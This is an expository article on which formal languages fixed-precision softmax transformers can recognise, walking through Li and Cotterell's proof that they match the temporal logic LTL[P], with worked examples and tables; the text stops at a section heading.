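# The formal languages that fixed-precision transformers can recognise without chain-of-thought

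## Background: transformers as language recognisers

A transformer is a neural network that maps a sequence of symbols to a sequence of vectors and refines those vectors over a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between positions by taking weighted sums. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Formal language theory studies sets of strings and the machines that can tell members of a set from non-members. We can apply this theory to describe precisely what a transformer can compute. We treat the transformer as a recogniser, which reads a whole string and either accepts or rejects it, and work out which sets of strings it can classify without error.

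The question is for which sets of strings one transformer, with its parameters fixed in advance, can correctly decide in a single pass whether a string of any length belongs to the set.

To recognise a language, a transformer must classify strings of every length correctly, even though any deployed model has a maximum input length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) defended this requirement in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey of the field. A cap on length makes every language finite, which removes the distinctions between most classes of language. The cap also keeps changing; it was 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo when they wrote. Some limits that theorists derived for unbounded strings also appear on short strings. In experiments from 2020, transformers failed to learn whether a count is odd or even on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026),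 in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, draw a comparison with finite automata, whose parameters also don't include an input length.

A language counts as recognisable if some setting of the transformer's parameters recognises it, even if training would not find that setting. If no such setting exists, training cannot produce a transformer that recognises the language.

### Strings, languages and automata

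An alphabet Σ is a finite set of symbols. A string over Σ is a finite sequence of symbols from Σ, so abb is a string of length 3 over the alphabet {a, b}. Σ∗ is the set of all strings over Σ, including the empty string. A language over Σ is any subset of Σ∗. For example, {ab, ba} is a language over {a, b}, and so is the infinite set of all strings that contain an a.

A deterministic finite automaton is a simple machine for recognising languages. It has a finite set of states, one of them initial and some of them accepting, and a transition rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next symbol. The automaton starts in the initial state, reads the string from left to right, and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can recognise the strings of a's and b's that have an even number of b's. Reading b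 switches the state, reading a leaves it unchanged, and "even" is both the initial state and the only accepting state. On abb, the states are even, even, odd, even, and the automaton accepts.

A language is regular if some deterministic finite automaton recognises it or, equivalently, if some regular expression describes it. A regular expression is built from single symbols and the empty set using union, concatenation, complement and the Kleene star. The star repeats a pattern zero or more times, so (ab)∗ describes the language containing the empty string, ab, abab and so on.

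Some simple languages are not regular. One example is aⁿbⁿ, the set of strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A finite automaton has finitely many states, so for some two different numbers i and j it reaches the same state after i a's as after j a's. It therefore accepts both aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ or rejects both, although only aⁱbⁱ is in the language.

Star-free languages are the regular languages that have an expression with no Kleene star, where complement is allowed. Some languages usually written with a star are star-free, such as (ab)∗. Over Σ = {a, b}, it consists of the strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. Each of these conditions can be expressed using only concatenation, complement and Σ∗, which is star-free because it is the complement of the empty set. No star-free expression exists for the strings with an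 even number of b's, or for (aa)∗, the strings of a's with even length. Both require modular counting, which means tracking only a count's remainder on division by a fixed number.

### The model, step by step

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) defines a recogniser that closely resembles the transformers used in practice. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) adopts it as a minimal transformer to which components can be added one at a time.

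The input is a string of N symbols followed by an end-of-string symbol at position N + 1. An embedding, which is a lookup table, turns each symbol into a vector of D numbers, where D is the width of the model. The vector depends only on the symbol, so the two b's in abb start with identical vectors. Most practical transformers add information about position at this point or inside attention, but this one does not. This choice is usually abbreviated as NoPE, for "no position encoding".

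Attention comes next. Three parameter matrices turn the vector at each position n into a query q(n), a key k(n) and a value v(n). The score between positions n and m is the dot product of the query at n with the key at m, scaled by the width:

s(n, m) = q(n) · k(m) / √D

The softmax function turns scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

α(n, m) = exp(s(n, m)) / [exp(s(n, 1)) + exp(s(n, 2)) + … + exp(s(n, n−1))]

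The output of attention at position n is then the weighted sum of the values:

o(n) = α(n, 1) v(1) + α(n, 2) v(2) + … + α(n, n−1) v(n−1)

Soft attention computes its weights with softmax. In exact arithmetic, every earlier position gets a positive weight, however small, and the weights add up to 1.

Both sums stop at n−1 because of strict future masking, which lets each position attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. Most transformers in use do let a position attend to itself, and this small difference affects what the model can recognise. Strict masking also leaves position 1 with nothing to attend to. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, set all the weights there to zero, so attention returns the zero vector.

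In a NoPE model, the mask is the only source of information about order. Without it, attention at the end-of-string position would give the same result for ab as for ba, because a sum of exact numbers does not depend on the order of its terms. With the mask, the b in ab receives a contribution from the a, but the b in ba does not, because it comes first. A second layer can use that difference.

The rest of the layer works on each position separately. It adds o(n) to the vector at position n and rescales the sum (layer normalisation). A feedforward network then applies a linear map, a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and a second linear map. The layer adds the network's output to its input and normalises again. After the last layer, a linear function maps the vector at the end-of-string position to a single number, and the model accepts the string if that number is positive.

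Such a model might recognise the strings that contain an a by giving every symbol the same score and setting the value to 1 at every a and 0 elsewhere. At the end of abb, each symbol has weight 1/3, so attention returns 1/3, while at the end of bbb it returns 0. A later step then tests whether the result is positive. In exact arithmetic this works at any length, since a single a among N symbols still produces 1/N.

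The number of layers does not grow with the length of the input. An automaton takes one step per symbol, whereas a transformer passes a string of a thousand symbols through the same layers as a string of three. This formal model excludes chain of thought, the intermediate tokens that a language model can write before its answer, because each token adds another round of computation.

### One set of parameters, and how many digits

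The model is uniform, meaning that one set of parameters handles strings of every length. Some constructions relax this by using position encodings that depend on the total length, and a few let the parameters themselves, or even their number, change with it. Strobl and colleagues regard these as progressively stronger assumptions, since learning such a transformer from data would require learning a new one for each maximum length. Extreme non-uniformity can make the question trivial. Over an alphabet with one symbol, there is only one string of each length. If each length can have a separate device, each device needs to store only one bit, and the family recognises every language over that alphabet, including those that no computer program can decide.

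Precision, the number of digits available for each value, matters as much as any feature of the architecture. Three precision regimes are common in the literature.

Under fixed precision, all parameters and intermediate values come from one finite set of numbers, such as a 16-bit or 32-bit hardware format, that does not grow with the input. The result of every operation, including the exponential and the division in the softmax, is rounded to a number in that set. The set also contains ∞ and −∞ to represent overflow, with rules such as exp(−∞) = 0 and x/∞ = 0 for finite x. Li and Cotterell (2026) point out that addition is not associative in this arithmetic, so the order in which the softmax adds its terms can change the result.

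Under logarithmic precision, the number of bits per value grows as the logarithm of the input length. Ten bits are enough to encode any position in a string of a thousand symbols, and twenty are enough for a million, so a model with this precision can store a position or a count exactly.

Arbitrary precision allows any real or rational number, and even a single rational number can encode an unlimited amount of information in its digits. Earlier work had shown that this made recurrent networks, which process a string one symbol at a time, look far stronger in theory than they were in practice.

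Researchers disagree about whether to study fixed or logarithmic precision. In the example above, with a lone a among N symbols, attention returns 1/N. If the smallest positive number available is 0.001, rounding to the nearest value turns 1/N into zero once N passes 2,000, and the result is the same as for a string with no a. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used this observation to argue for logarithmic precision, under which attention can still spread evenly over the whole string. Kolaitis and Sengupta also treat logarithmic precision as the usual choice, because constant precision puts so many transformer variants in the same small complexity class that it is less useful for distinguishing them. Li and Cotterell (2025) argued for fixed precision because real transformers run on a fixed number of bits, so theories that let precision grow tend to overestimate what they can do.

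Fixed precision describes the hardware more accurately. But in a 32-bit format, 1/N rounds to zero only for strings far longer than any context window, so a limit that depends on attention weights rounding to zero need not apply at the lengths people use.

### Three operators of temporal logic

Logic classifies languages more finely than automata do, because it is easy to add or remove one operator and see what changes. Linear temporal logic makes statements about positions in a string, treating earlier positions as the past. Its basic statements have the form "the symbol here is a", which can be written as just a, and it combines them with "and", "or" and "not". Three further operators refer to the past.

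P means "at some earlier position", so the formula P a holds at position n if an a occurs strictly before n. Y, for "yesterday", means "at the previous position", and is false at position 1, which has no predecessor. S means "since", and the formula b S a holds at n if an a occurs at some earlier position and every position strictly between that a and n carries a b.

The table shows the values of four formulas on abb. Position 4, just past the end of the string, contains the transformer's end-of-string symbol. A string satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the position of this symbol.

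| Formula | Position 1 (a) | Position 2 (b) | Position 3 (b) | Position 4 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P a | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Y a | no | yes | no | no |
| Y b | no | no | yes | yes |
| b S a | no | yes | yes | yes |

On this string, b S a and P a have the same truth value at every position. The same is true of any string over a and b alone, because only b's can follow the last a. The two formulas can differ if the string contains a third symbol. At the end of acb, P a is true but b S a is false, because there is a c after the a.

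S can express both of the other operators. The formula "true S a" places no condition on the positions between the a and the current position, so it means P a. The formula "false S a" can hold only if there are no positions in between, because no position satisfies "false". The a must then be immediately before the current position, so the formula means Y a.

Each logic's name lists its operators. LTL[P] has only P, LTL[P,Y] has P and Y, and LTL[S] is the full logic. Results by Hans Kamp (1968) and by Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert (1971) together show that LTL[S] defines exactly the star-free languages. LTL[P] is much weaker, and Li and Cotterell (2025) proved it equal in power to the transformer described above. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), which takes LTL[P] from Li and Cotterell, links P's restriction to strictly past positions with the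 strict mask in attention.

### The test languages

A handful of small languages serve as test cases throughout this literature, both in proofs and in experiments on trained models.

| Language | Expression | A member | A non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b | bΣ∗ | ba | ab |
| Ends with b | Σ∗b | ab | ba |
| Contains a | Σ∗aΣ∗ | bab | bb |
| Contains a and later b, not necessarily adjacent | Σ∗aΣ∗bΣ∗ | acb | bca |
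| Contains ab adjacent | Σ∗abΣ∗ | cab | acb |
| Repetitions of ab | (ab)∗ | abab | aba |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 2 | (a(ab)∗b)∗ | aabb | aaabbb |
| PARITY: an even number of b's | a∗(ba∗ba∗)∗ | abb | ab |
| Equal blocks, aⁿbⁿ | none; not regular | aabb | aab |

Several of these languages have nearly identical formulas. "Contains a and later b" is P(b and P a), which holds when there is a b at some earlier position and an a somewhere before that b. "Contains ab adjacent" is P(b and Y a), which replaces the inner P with Y. The two languages differ only if the alphabet has a third symbol. Over {a, b}, any string with an a somewhere before a b also has an a directly before a b, at the point where the run of a's ends.

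The languages "starts with b" and "ends with b" are reversals of each other, but their formulas are very different. "Ends with b" is Y b. "Starts with b" is P(b and not P true), which is true when an earlier position carries a b and has no position before it. This formula is false on abb because the only position with nothing before it carries an a.

In the bracket language, a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, and the depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. The language (ab)∗ is the same language with a maximum depth of 1. Linguists and computer scientists call these bounded Dyck languages and often use them as simple models of the nested structure of sentences.

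PARITY is the standard example of a regular language that is not star-free. Some papers define it by an odd count instead of an even one, but this doesn't affect whether a transformer can recognise it, because reversing the answers of a recogniser for one version gives a recogniser for the other. The language aⁿbⁿ is not regular, and the remaining seven are all star-free.

### How the research programme arose

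Strobl and colleagues recount in their survey that theorists compared transformers with finite automata, counter machines and Turing machines after similar comparisons had succeeded for recurrent networks, and borrowed Boolean circuits from the study of feedforward networks. From 2019, Jorge Pérez and colleagues showed that a transformer with arbitrary precision and unlimited intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that, under other assumptions, transformers cannot handle PARITY. That same year, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on balanced brackets of unlimited depth, a non-regular language, and reported near-perfect results on longer strings. Much of the apparent conflict between these results came from differences in precision, attention, position encoding and the definition of recognition, and Strobl and colleagues set out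 to sort the results by those assumptions. Researchers used circuit complexity to find upper bounds on what transformers could do, then turned to formal logic in search of exact answers. In 2023 Dana Angluin, David Chiang and Andy Yang showed that transformers whose attention reads a single position recognise exactly the star-free languages. Strobl and colleagues listed as an open question whether some logic exactly describes the power of softmax attention, and Li and Cotterell answered it for fixed precision in 2025.

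## From a transformer to a logical formula: the upper bound

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that this model recognises exactly the languages that LTL[P] defines. It is the conference version of the paper that defined the recogniser above. The theorem assumes fixed precision (F is the finite set of numbers), soft attention, strict future masking, no position encoding, and a decision to accept or reject at the end-of-string symbol. The width and the number of layers can take any fixed value. The proof uses one attention head per layer because extra heads add no power.

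The conference abstract calls this model a "restricted idealization" of fixed-precision transformers, whereas an earlier version stressed how closely it mirrors practical implementations. The newer wording is more accurate, because small changes to the conditions can change which languages the model can recognise. One such condition is the position where we read the output. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds* uses a variant with no end-of-string symbol and an output at every position. If we read the output at the last ordinary symbol, the model could recognise "ends with b" by checking whether that symbol is b, but no LTL[P] formula defines that language.

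The upper bound states that every such transformer has an equivalent LTL[P] formula. The theorem also states the converse, that every LTL[P] formula has an equivalent transformer, which needs a separate construction. Because every LTL[P] language is star-free, the upper bound implies that no transformer of this kind, however wide or deep, recognises PARITY or aⁿbⁿ. Before this theorem, the best upper bound for soft attention at fixed precision was C-RASP, a more powerful language that can count earlier positions and compare the counts.

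*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) uses a temporal logic that can also count across the prompt to characterise a different architecture, in which one network reads the prompt and another writes the output. When the prompt is empty, there is nothing to count and the logic reduces to the same logic, LTL[P].

### A formula for every possible value

A formula is true or false at each position, while a transformer layer produces a vector of numbers at each position. Li and Cotterell connect the two by giving each possible value of each coordinate its own formula. The formula [u = f](x) is true at position x exactly when the quantity u has the value f there. A set of formulas simulates a layer if it contains one such formula for each coordinate of the vector and each number f in F. This is possible only because F is finite. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, and a 16-bit format has at most 65,536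 values, so simulating one layer would take up to about 50 million formulas.

The proof goes through the transformer one operation at a time. At each step it assumes formulas for the operation's inputs and builds formulas for its outputs.

The translation starts with the embedding, which depends only on the symbol. Suppose the width is 1, and the embedding sends a to 1 and sends both b and the end-of-string symbol to 0. Then [u = 1](x) is "x carries a", and [u = 0](x) is "x carries b or the end-of-string symbol". For any other value f, [u = f](x) is "false". With a position encoding, the vector would also depend on where x is in the string, and the logic would need extra basic statements about positions.

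Next come the operations that work on each position separately. Take a toy number set with just three members, 0, 1 and ∞, which Li and Cotterell use in their own proof. The sum 1 + 1 is too large for this set, so it overflows to ∞. If we already have formulas for two coordinates u and v, we can write one for their sum:

[u + v = 1](x) is ([u = 0](x) and [v = 1](x)) or ([u = 1](x) and [v = 0](x))

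The sum is 0 when both coordinates are 0, and ∞ in all other cases. Each formula lists the rows of an addition table that produce a given result.

Any function of a fixed number of inputs from F has a table like this. For m inputs, the table has |F|ᵐ rows, where |F| is the size of F. Adding two 16-bit numbers takes about 4.3 billion rows, and a feedforward network acting on a whole vector takes far more, but the table is always finite. It lists results after rounding, so the proof needs no theory of rounding errors here. The same argument applies whether the function is linear, a ReLU or layer normalisation. In their later paper, Li and Cotterell (2026) therefore allow any function from vectors to vectors in place of the feedforward network.

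This argument covers everything in the transformer except two sums inside attention, the softmax denominator and the weighted sum of the values. Both run over all earlier positions, so the number of terms grows with the string's length and no single table can cover them.

### A logic with two position variables

Attention compares a query at one position with a key at another, but an LTL[P] formula describes only one position at a time. Li and Cotterell therefore carry out the proof in PFO², the past fragment of first-order logic with two variables, whose formulas can refer to two positions at once.

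PFO² has basic statements such as a(x), "position x carries an a", and x < y, "x comes before y". It combines them with "and", "or" and "not". It also has a restricted quantifier, ∃y<x, which means "there is a position y before x such that". Only the names x and y are available, but a formula can reuse them. For example, this formula holds at the end of a string that contains an a and later a b:

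∃y<x: (b(y) and ∃x<y: a(x))

At the start, x is the end-of-string position. The outer quantifier binds y to the position of a b. The inner quantifier then reuses x for the position of an a before that b, so the formula can no longer refer to the end of the string.

This loss of access limits what the logic can express. The "since" formula b S a is naturally written with three variables: one for the current position, one for the position of the a, and one that ranges over the positions in between, each of which must carry a b. Full first-order logic allows three variables and defines all the star-free languages.

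PFO² and LTL[P] have the same expressive power. To translate LTL[P] into PFO², we replace Pψ with its definition, ∃y<x: ψ(y). For the other direction, take a formula ∃y<x: θ(x, y). Since PFO² has only two variables, θ must be a combination of statements about x alone, statements about y alone, and comparisons between x and y. The quantifier requires y to come before x, so we can replace each comparison with "true" or "false". We can then rearrange θ into alternatives of the form "A(x) and B(y)". Since A(x) does not involve y, we can move it outside the quantifier, and each alternative becomes "A and P B".

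For instance, over the alphabet {a, b}, "some earlier position has the same symbol as this one" becomes (a and P a) or (b and P b). Repeating this step from the innermost quantifiers outward removes every quantifier and leaves an LTL[P] formula that is true at exactly the same positions as the original.

### Counting up to a threshold

By reusing its two names, PFO² can count earlier positions up to any limit we choose in advance. "At least one earlier position satisfies φ" is ∃y<x: φ(y). "At least two" is:

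∃y<x: (φ(y) and ∃x<y: φ(x))

The LTL[P] formula P(φ and Pφ) is true when at least two earlier positions satisfy φ, because it requires an earlier position that satisfies φ and has another such position before it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds* gives the general rule that at least k + 1 earlier positions satisfy φ if some earlier position satisfies φ and has at least k other such positions before it. "Exactly k" means at least k but not at least k + 1.

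Each threshold needs its own formula, with one more level of nesting than the last. The formula for "at least three a's" is true whether a string has three a's or three hundred. This method cannot express "as many a's as b's", which requires comparing two counts of any size.

This method runs into a difficulty with attention, where we often want to count the earlier positions y that have a particular score with the current position x. The score depends on both x and y, but the counting formula overwrites x as soon as it moves to a second position. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds* deals with this by splitting into cases according to the query at x. A query is a fixed-width vector with entries from F, so there are finitely many possible queries. For each query q, the formula checks that the query at x is q, then counts the earlier positions whose keys have the required score with q. Once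 q is fixed, the score depends only on y, so the formula can safely overwrite x.

### The softmax denominator

The softmax denominator at position x is the sum of exp(s) over all earlier positions, where s is the score. Exponentials are never negative, so the running total never decreases.

In the toy number set, each exponential is 0, 1 or ∞, and three formulas describe the sum:

| Value of the sum | When it occurs |
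|---|---|
| 0 | No earlier term is 1 or ∞ |
| 1 | Exactly one earlier term is 1, and none is ∞ |
| ∞ | At least two earlier terms are 1, or at least one is ∞ |

We never need to count past two, because two 1's already overflow to ∞ and, by convention, adding any non-negative number to ∞ gives ∞.

The same method works for a larger number set but needs more cases. If F is {0, 1, 2, 3, ∞}, the sum equals 3 when the positive terms are three 1's, a 1 and a 2, or a single 3. Four or more positive terms always overflow.

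For an arbitrary number set F, the argument depends on three assumptions, which *Quantitative Generalization Bounds* makes explicit. The sum must depend only on which terms occur and how often, adding zeros must not change it, and there must be a number K such that more than K copies of any positive number add up to ∞. The formula then only has to distinguish whether each positive number in F occurs 0, 1, …, K or more than K times, so there are finitely many cases. These assumptions do not follow from F being finite. For example, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic the order of the terms can change a rounded sum.

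### The maximum attention span

The weighted sum is harder because the values can be negative. If the terms are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 without ever settling, so knowing that each term appears more than K times would not give us the total.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that full first-order logic can describe sums of this kind, with rounding after each addition. That would show that transformers recognise only star-free languages, a weaker upper bound than Li and Cotterell's. To stay within PFO², Li and Cotterell use the fact that at fixed precision only a limited number of attention weights can be non-zero.

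Softmax weights add up to 1, and no non-zero weight can be smaller than the smallest positive number in F. If that number is 0.001, there is room for at most 1,000 non-zero weights. Li and Cotterell call the limit the maximum attention span and give this formula for it:

N_max = ⌊ min(1, largest finite number in F) / smallest positive number in F ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The minimum in the numerator covers unusual number sets whose largest finite member is below 1. In the toy set, the largest finite number and the smallest positive number are both 1, so the span is 1.

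The true limit can be somewhat higher, depending on how the arithmetic rounds. For example, rounding to the nearest value roughly doubles it when the weights are equal. The proof still holds because it only requires the number to have some finite limit.

The table below applies the formula to four number formats, using their standard definitions. The figures do not come from Li and Cotterell. The last column is for hardware that replaces subnormal numbers with zero. Subnormals are the smallest numbers in a format and have fewer significant digits than the rest.

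| Format | Smallest positive number | Maximum attention span | Span without subnormals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (single precision) | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ | 2¹⁴⁹, about 7.1 × 10⁴⁴ | 2¹²⁶, about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 2⁻²⁴ | 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 2⁻¹³³ | 2¹³³, about 1.1 × 10⁴⁰ | 2¹²⁶, about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |
| 8-bit (E5M2) | 2⁻¹⁶ | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 |

The span depends on how a format allocates its bits as well as how many it has. Half precision and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 devotes more of them to the exponent and so reaches much smaller numbers. E4M3, the other common 8-bit format, would have a span of only 512, but it has no value for infinity, so the proof's overflow rule does not apply to it directly. All these figures assume that the softmax runs in the stated format.

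The span is also an upper limit that attention may not reach. The largest finite number in half precision is 65,504. If every score is 0, every exponential is 1, and under the proof's assumptions the denominator overflows after roughly 65,500 positions, far fewer than 16.8 million. All the weights then become zero.

The span limits how many positions can receive weight, not how far away they can be. If one position has a score of 0 and all the others have −∞, that position gets all the weight, even if it is a billion symbols back.

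The observation behind the span appeared earlier in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), where Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a softmax with p-bit numbers has at most 2^(2ᵖ) non-zero weights. Their bound is very loose. For 16 bits it is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, compared with 2²⁴ from the formula above. Merrill and Sabharwal used the limit on non-zero weights to argue for logarithmic precision, and Li and Cotterell later used it as a step in their proof.

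*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), by Andy Yang, Michaël Cadilhac and David Chiang, also uses the term "fixed precision", but its model does not have this limit. The model leaves numbers that grow like n or shrink like 1/n unrounded so that attention weights do not vanish. The proof given here therefore does not apply to it.

### The weighted sum and the finished formula

Given the span, we can describe the weighted sum. For a fixed query q and denominator Z, the weight at an earlier position y is exp(s)/Z, rounded, where s is the score between q and the key at y. This weight depends only on y, so we have a formula for each possible weight, and another for each possible value at y.

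The sum contains at most N_max terms with non-zero weight. We can therefore list every collection of up to N_max pairs, each made of a non-zero weight and a value. For each collection, threshold counting gives a formula that is true when exactly those pairs occur among the earlier positions. To express that the sum equals f, we take the disjunction of the formulas for all collections that add up to f. This also works for negative values, because we compute each collection's total when we list it. Terms with zero weight add nothing, by convention even when the value is infinite.

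Under the same conventions, any finite number divided by ∞ is 0, so if the denominator overflows, every weight with a finite exponential becomes zero. This rule does not cover ∞/∞, which arises when an exponential is infinite. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds* sets the attention output to zero whenever the denominator is 0 or ∞. It also subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, as practical implementations do, so that no exponential exceeds 1.

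We can test the method on the simple recogniser for "contains an a" from earlier, which gives every symbol the same score and has the value 1 at each a and 0 elsewhere. In the toy arithmetic, with all scores set to 0, every exponential is 1. If the string has exactly one symbol, the denominator is 1 and attention returns that symbol's value. If it has two or more, the denominator overflows, the weights vanish and attention returns 0. The output at the end of the string is therefore 1 exactly when this formula holds:

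P a and not P(P true)

The first part requires an a somewhere in the string. The second part rules out any string with two or more symbols, because some position in such a string has another before it. So this model accepts only the string "a", rather than every string that contains an a. The formula describes the model correctly because it describes the computation after rounding. A transformer needs a more careful design to recognise "contains an a" at every length.

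After attention, the layer adds the attention output to the original vector, normalises the result and applies the feedforward network. Each of these operations is a finite table, so we get formulas for every coordinate at the end of the layer. The next layer repeats the same steps, starting from these formulas instead of the embedding's. After the last layer, another table gives a formula for each possible final output, and we join the formulas for all the positive outputs with "or". The transformer accepts the string exactly when the resulting formula is true at the end-of-string position.

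The formula may mention the end-of-string symbol, which is not in the original alphabet Σ, so we replace "x carries the end-of-string symbol" with "x carries none of the symbols in Σ". Translating from PFO² back to LTL[P] then completes the proof. The same simulation works for language models, which output a probability for each next symbol. Those probabilities also come from F, so each one has a formula.

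The formula would be far too large to write out for any real model. Under the assumptions in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds*, each attention layer requires counting up to K + 1, and each step of the count adds a level of nesting, so a model with L layers needs up to L(K + 1) nested uses of P. This depth depends on the model and its number format but not on input length, so a single formula covers strings of every length.

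## From a logical formula to a transformer: the lower bound

Given the upper bound, these transformers could still be weaker than LTL[P]. This is a real concern, because the recogniser for "contains an a" ended up accepting only the string "a". Li and Cotterell rule out this possibility with a procedure that compiles any LTL[P] formula into the weights of a fixed-precision transformer.

The procedure is adapted from Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), who worked with attention that reads exactly one position. The operator P is easy to implement there because the chosen position gets all the weight, even when others would serve equally well. Softmax divides the weight among all the suitable positions, and at fixed precision the shares can round to zero. Most of the new work in the proof deals with this problem.

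### One coordinate for each subformula

The lower-bound proof gives every subformula its own coordinate, reversing the upper-bound proof, which gives every possible value of every coordinate its own formula. The coordinate holds 1 at positions where the subformula is true and 0 where it is false. We build the coordinates from the innermost subformulas outwards, so at each step we can assume that the coordinates for the smaller subformulas are already correct.

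The embedding encodes the basic statements. Over the alphabet {a, b}, it fills four coordinates: one for a, one for b, one for the end-of-string symbol, and one that holds 1 at every position. The symbol b starts as (0, 1, 0, 1). The constant coordinate represents "true" and also gives attention a constant to use, since attention in this model has no bias terms. All other coordinates start at 0 and are available for later steps.

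The feedforward network handles the logical connectives. If u and v are the coordinates of two subformulas, it computes:

not u: 1 − u

u and v: ReLU(u + v − 1)

The sum u + v − 1 is 1 if both subformulas are true, and 0 or −1 otherwise. ReLU leaves 1 and 0 unchanged and turns −1 into 0. The network writes the result to a spare coordinate. That coordinate held 0, so the result stays the same when the layer adds the network's output to its input. We can build "or" from "not" and "and", or compute it directly as 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v).

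Long combinations of connectives don't need many layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, shows that one feedforward network can compute any true-or-false function of m inputs. The network has 2ᵐ hidden units, one for each combination of input values.

### Attending to the positions where ψ holds

Now suppose that some coordinate already represents ψ, and we want a coordinate for Pψ. The feedforward network cannot help, because it sees only one position. Attention has to look back and report whether ψ was true anywhere earlier. Li and Cotterell choose these settings:

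| Vector | Setting |
|---|---|
| Query at position n | ∞ in ψ's coordinate, 0 in all others |
| Key at position m | the vector at m, with 1 subtracted from every coordinate |
| Value at position m | ψ's coordinate, copied into a spare coordinate |

In ψ's coordinate, the key is 0 if ψ is true at m and −1 if it is false. Multiplying by the query gives scores of 0 and −∞ respectively, whose exponentials are 1 and 0, so positions where ψ is false get no weight. If ψ was true at k > 0 earlier positions, each has weight 1/k and value 1, so the output is 1. If ψ was never true, the output is 0, so in both cases the output equals the truth value of Pψ.

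The construction fails once k exceeds the maximum attention span, because every weight then rounds to zero and the output is 0 even though Pψ is true. Attending only to positions where ψ holds helps, because a single a among a million b's then gets all the weight, but with a million a's, each weight can still round to zero.

### The two-layer repair

Let M be the largest number of positions that the head can handle. The head is correct whenever ψ has been true at most M times. Its only error is to return 0 when ψ has been true more than M times.

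The repair uses this faulty output to mark at most M positions, however long the string is. The feedforward network in the same layer marks a position if ψ is true there and the head returned 1 there. The first occurrence of ψ gets no mark, because no other occurrence precedes it. Occurrences 2 to M + 1 get marks. From occurrence M + 2 onward, each occurrence has more than M others before it, so the head returns 0 and the occurrence gets no mark.

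A second head, in the next layer, attends equally to the marked positions, which are few enough that its weights never round to zero. It returns 1 exactly when ψ has already been true at least twice. The first head correctly handles the remaining case, where ψ has been true only once before, so the feedforward network combines the two heads' outputs with "or".

In logical notation, the construction rebuilds Pψ as P(ψ and Pψ) or Pψ. Both copies of Pψ in the new formula stand for the output of the faulty first head, so the definition is not circular.

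Li and Cotterell illustrate the repair with an attention span of 1. The table follows their example, where ψ is "the symbol here is a" and the string is ababa. It also includes the end-of-string position.

| Coordinate | a | b | a | b | a | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark: ψ and first head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
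| First head or second head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head's output is wrong from position 4 onwards, where there are two or more earlier a's. By then the second a carries a mark, which the second head detects. The bottom row shows the correct value of P a at every position.

Marking only the first occurrence of ψ, using "ψ and not Pψ", would not work, though it might seem simpler. Any head can handle a single marked position, but the faulty head returns 0 again after M occurrences, so this rule would also mark every occurrence beyond that point. The second head would then eventually fail in the same way as the first.

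Rounding causes a smaller problem. The proof treats the output of a working head as exactly 1, but 1/3 has no exact binary or decimal representation. With two decimal digits, three weights of 1/3 are each rounded to 0.33 and add up to 0.99. Yang and colleagues' *Cookbook* corrects such values with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. For non-negative x, we can write the ramp as 1 − ReLU(1 − x/ε), which maps 0 to 0 and every x ≥ ε to exactly 1. Since the number set is finite, the head has a smallest possible non-zero output, and we can set ε at or below it.

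Each P therefore costs two layers, plus perhaps an extra one for cleaning up.

### Compiling "starts with b"

The formula for "starts with b" is P(b and not P true). We write φ for the inner part, "b and not P true", so the whole formula is Pφ.

With an attention span of 1, the compiled model needs three layers:

1. The first layer's head attends equally to all earlier positions and returns h₁, the faulty version of P true. Because "true" holds everywhere, the marks are the same as h₁, and the feedforward network has nothing to do.
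2. The second layer's head attends to the positions where h₁ is 1 and returns h₂. The feedforward network then computes φ in a single step, as ReLU(b − h₁ − h₂), which is 1 only if b is 1 and both heads returned 0.
3. The third layer's head attends to the positions where φ is 1. This P needs no repair, since φ can be true only at the first position.

The output layer copies the last head's result from the end-of-string position. The table traces the model on ba, which is in the language, and on ab, which is not.

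| Coordinate | ba: b | ba: a | ba: end | ab: a | ab: b | ab: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| φ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pφ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final value is 1 for ba and 0 for ab, so the model accepts the first and rejects the second.

The second head matters once a string has three symbols. On aab, the b has two positions before it, so h₁ is 0 there. Without h₂, the model would treat this b as the first symbol and accept. Because h₂ is 1 at that position, φ is 0 and the model correctly rejects.

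### Mirrored coordinates and layer normalisation

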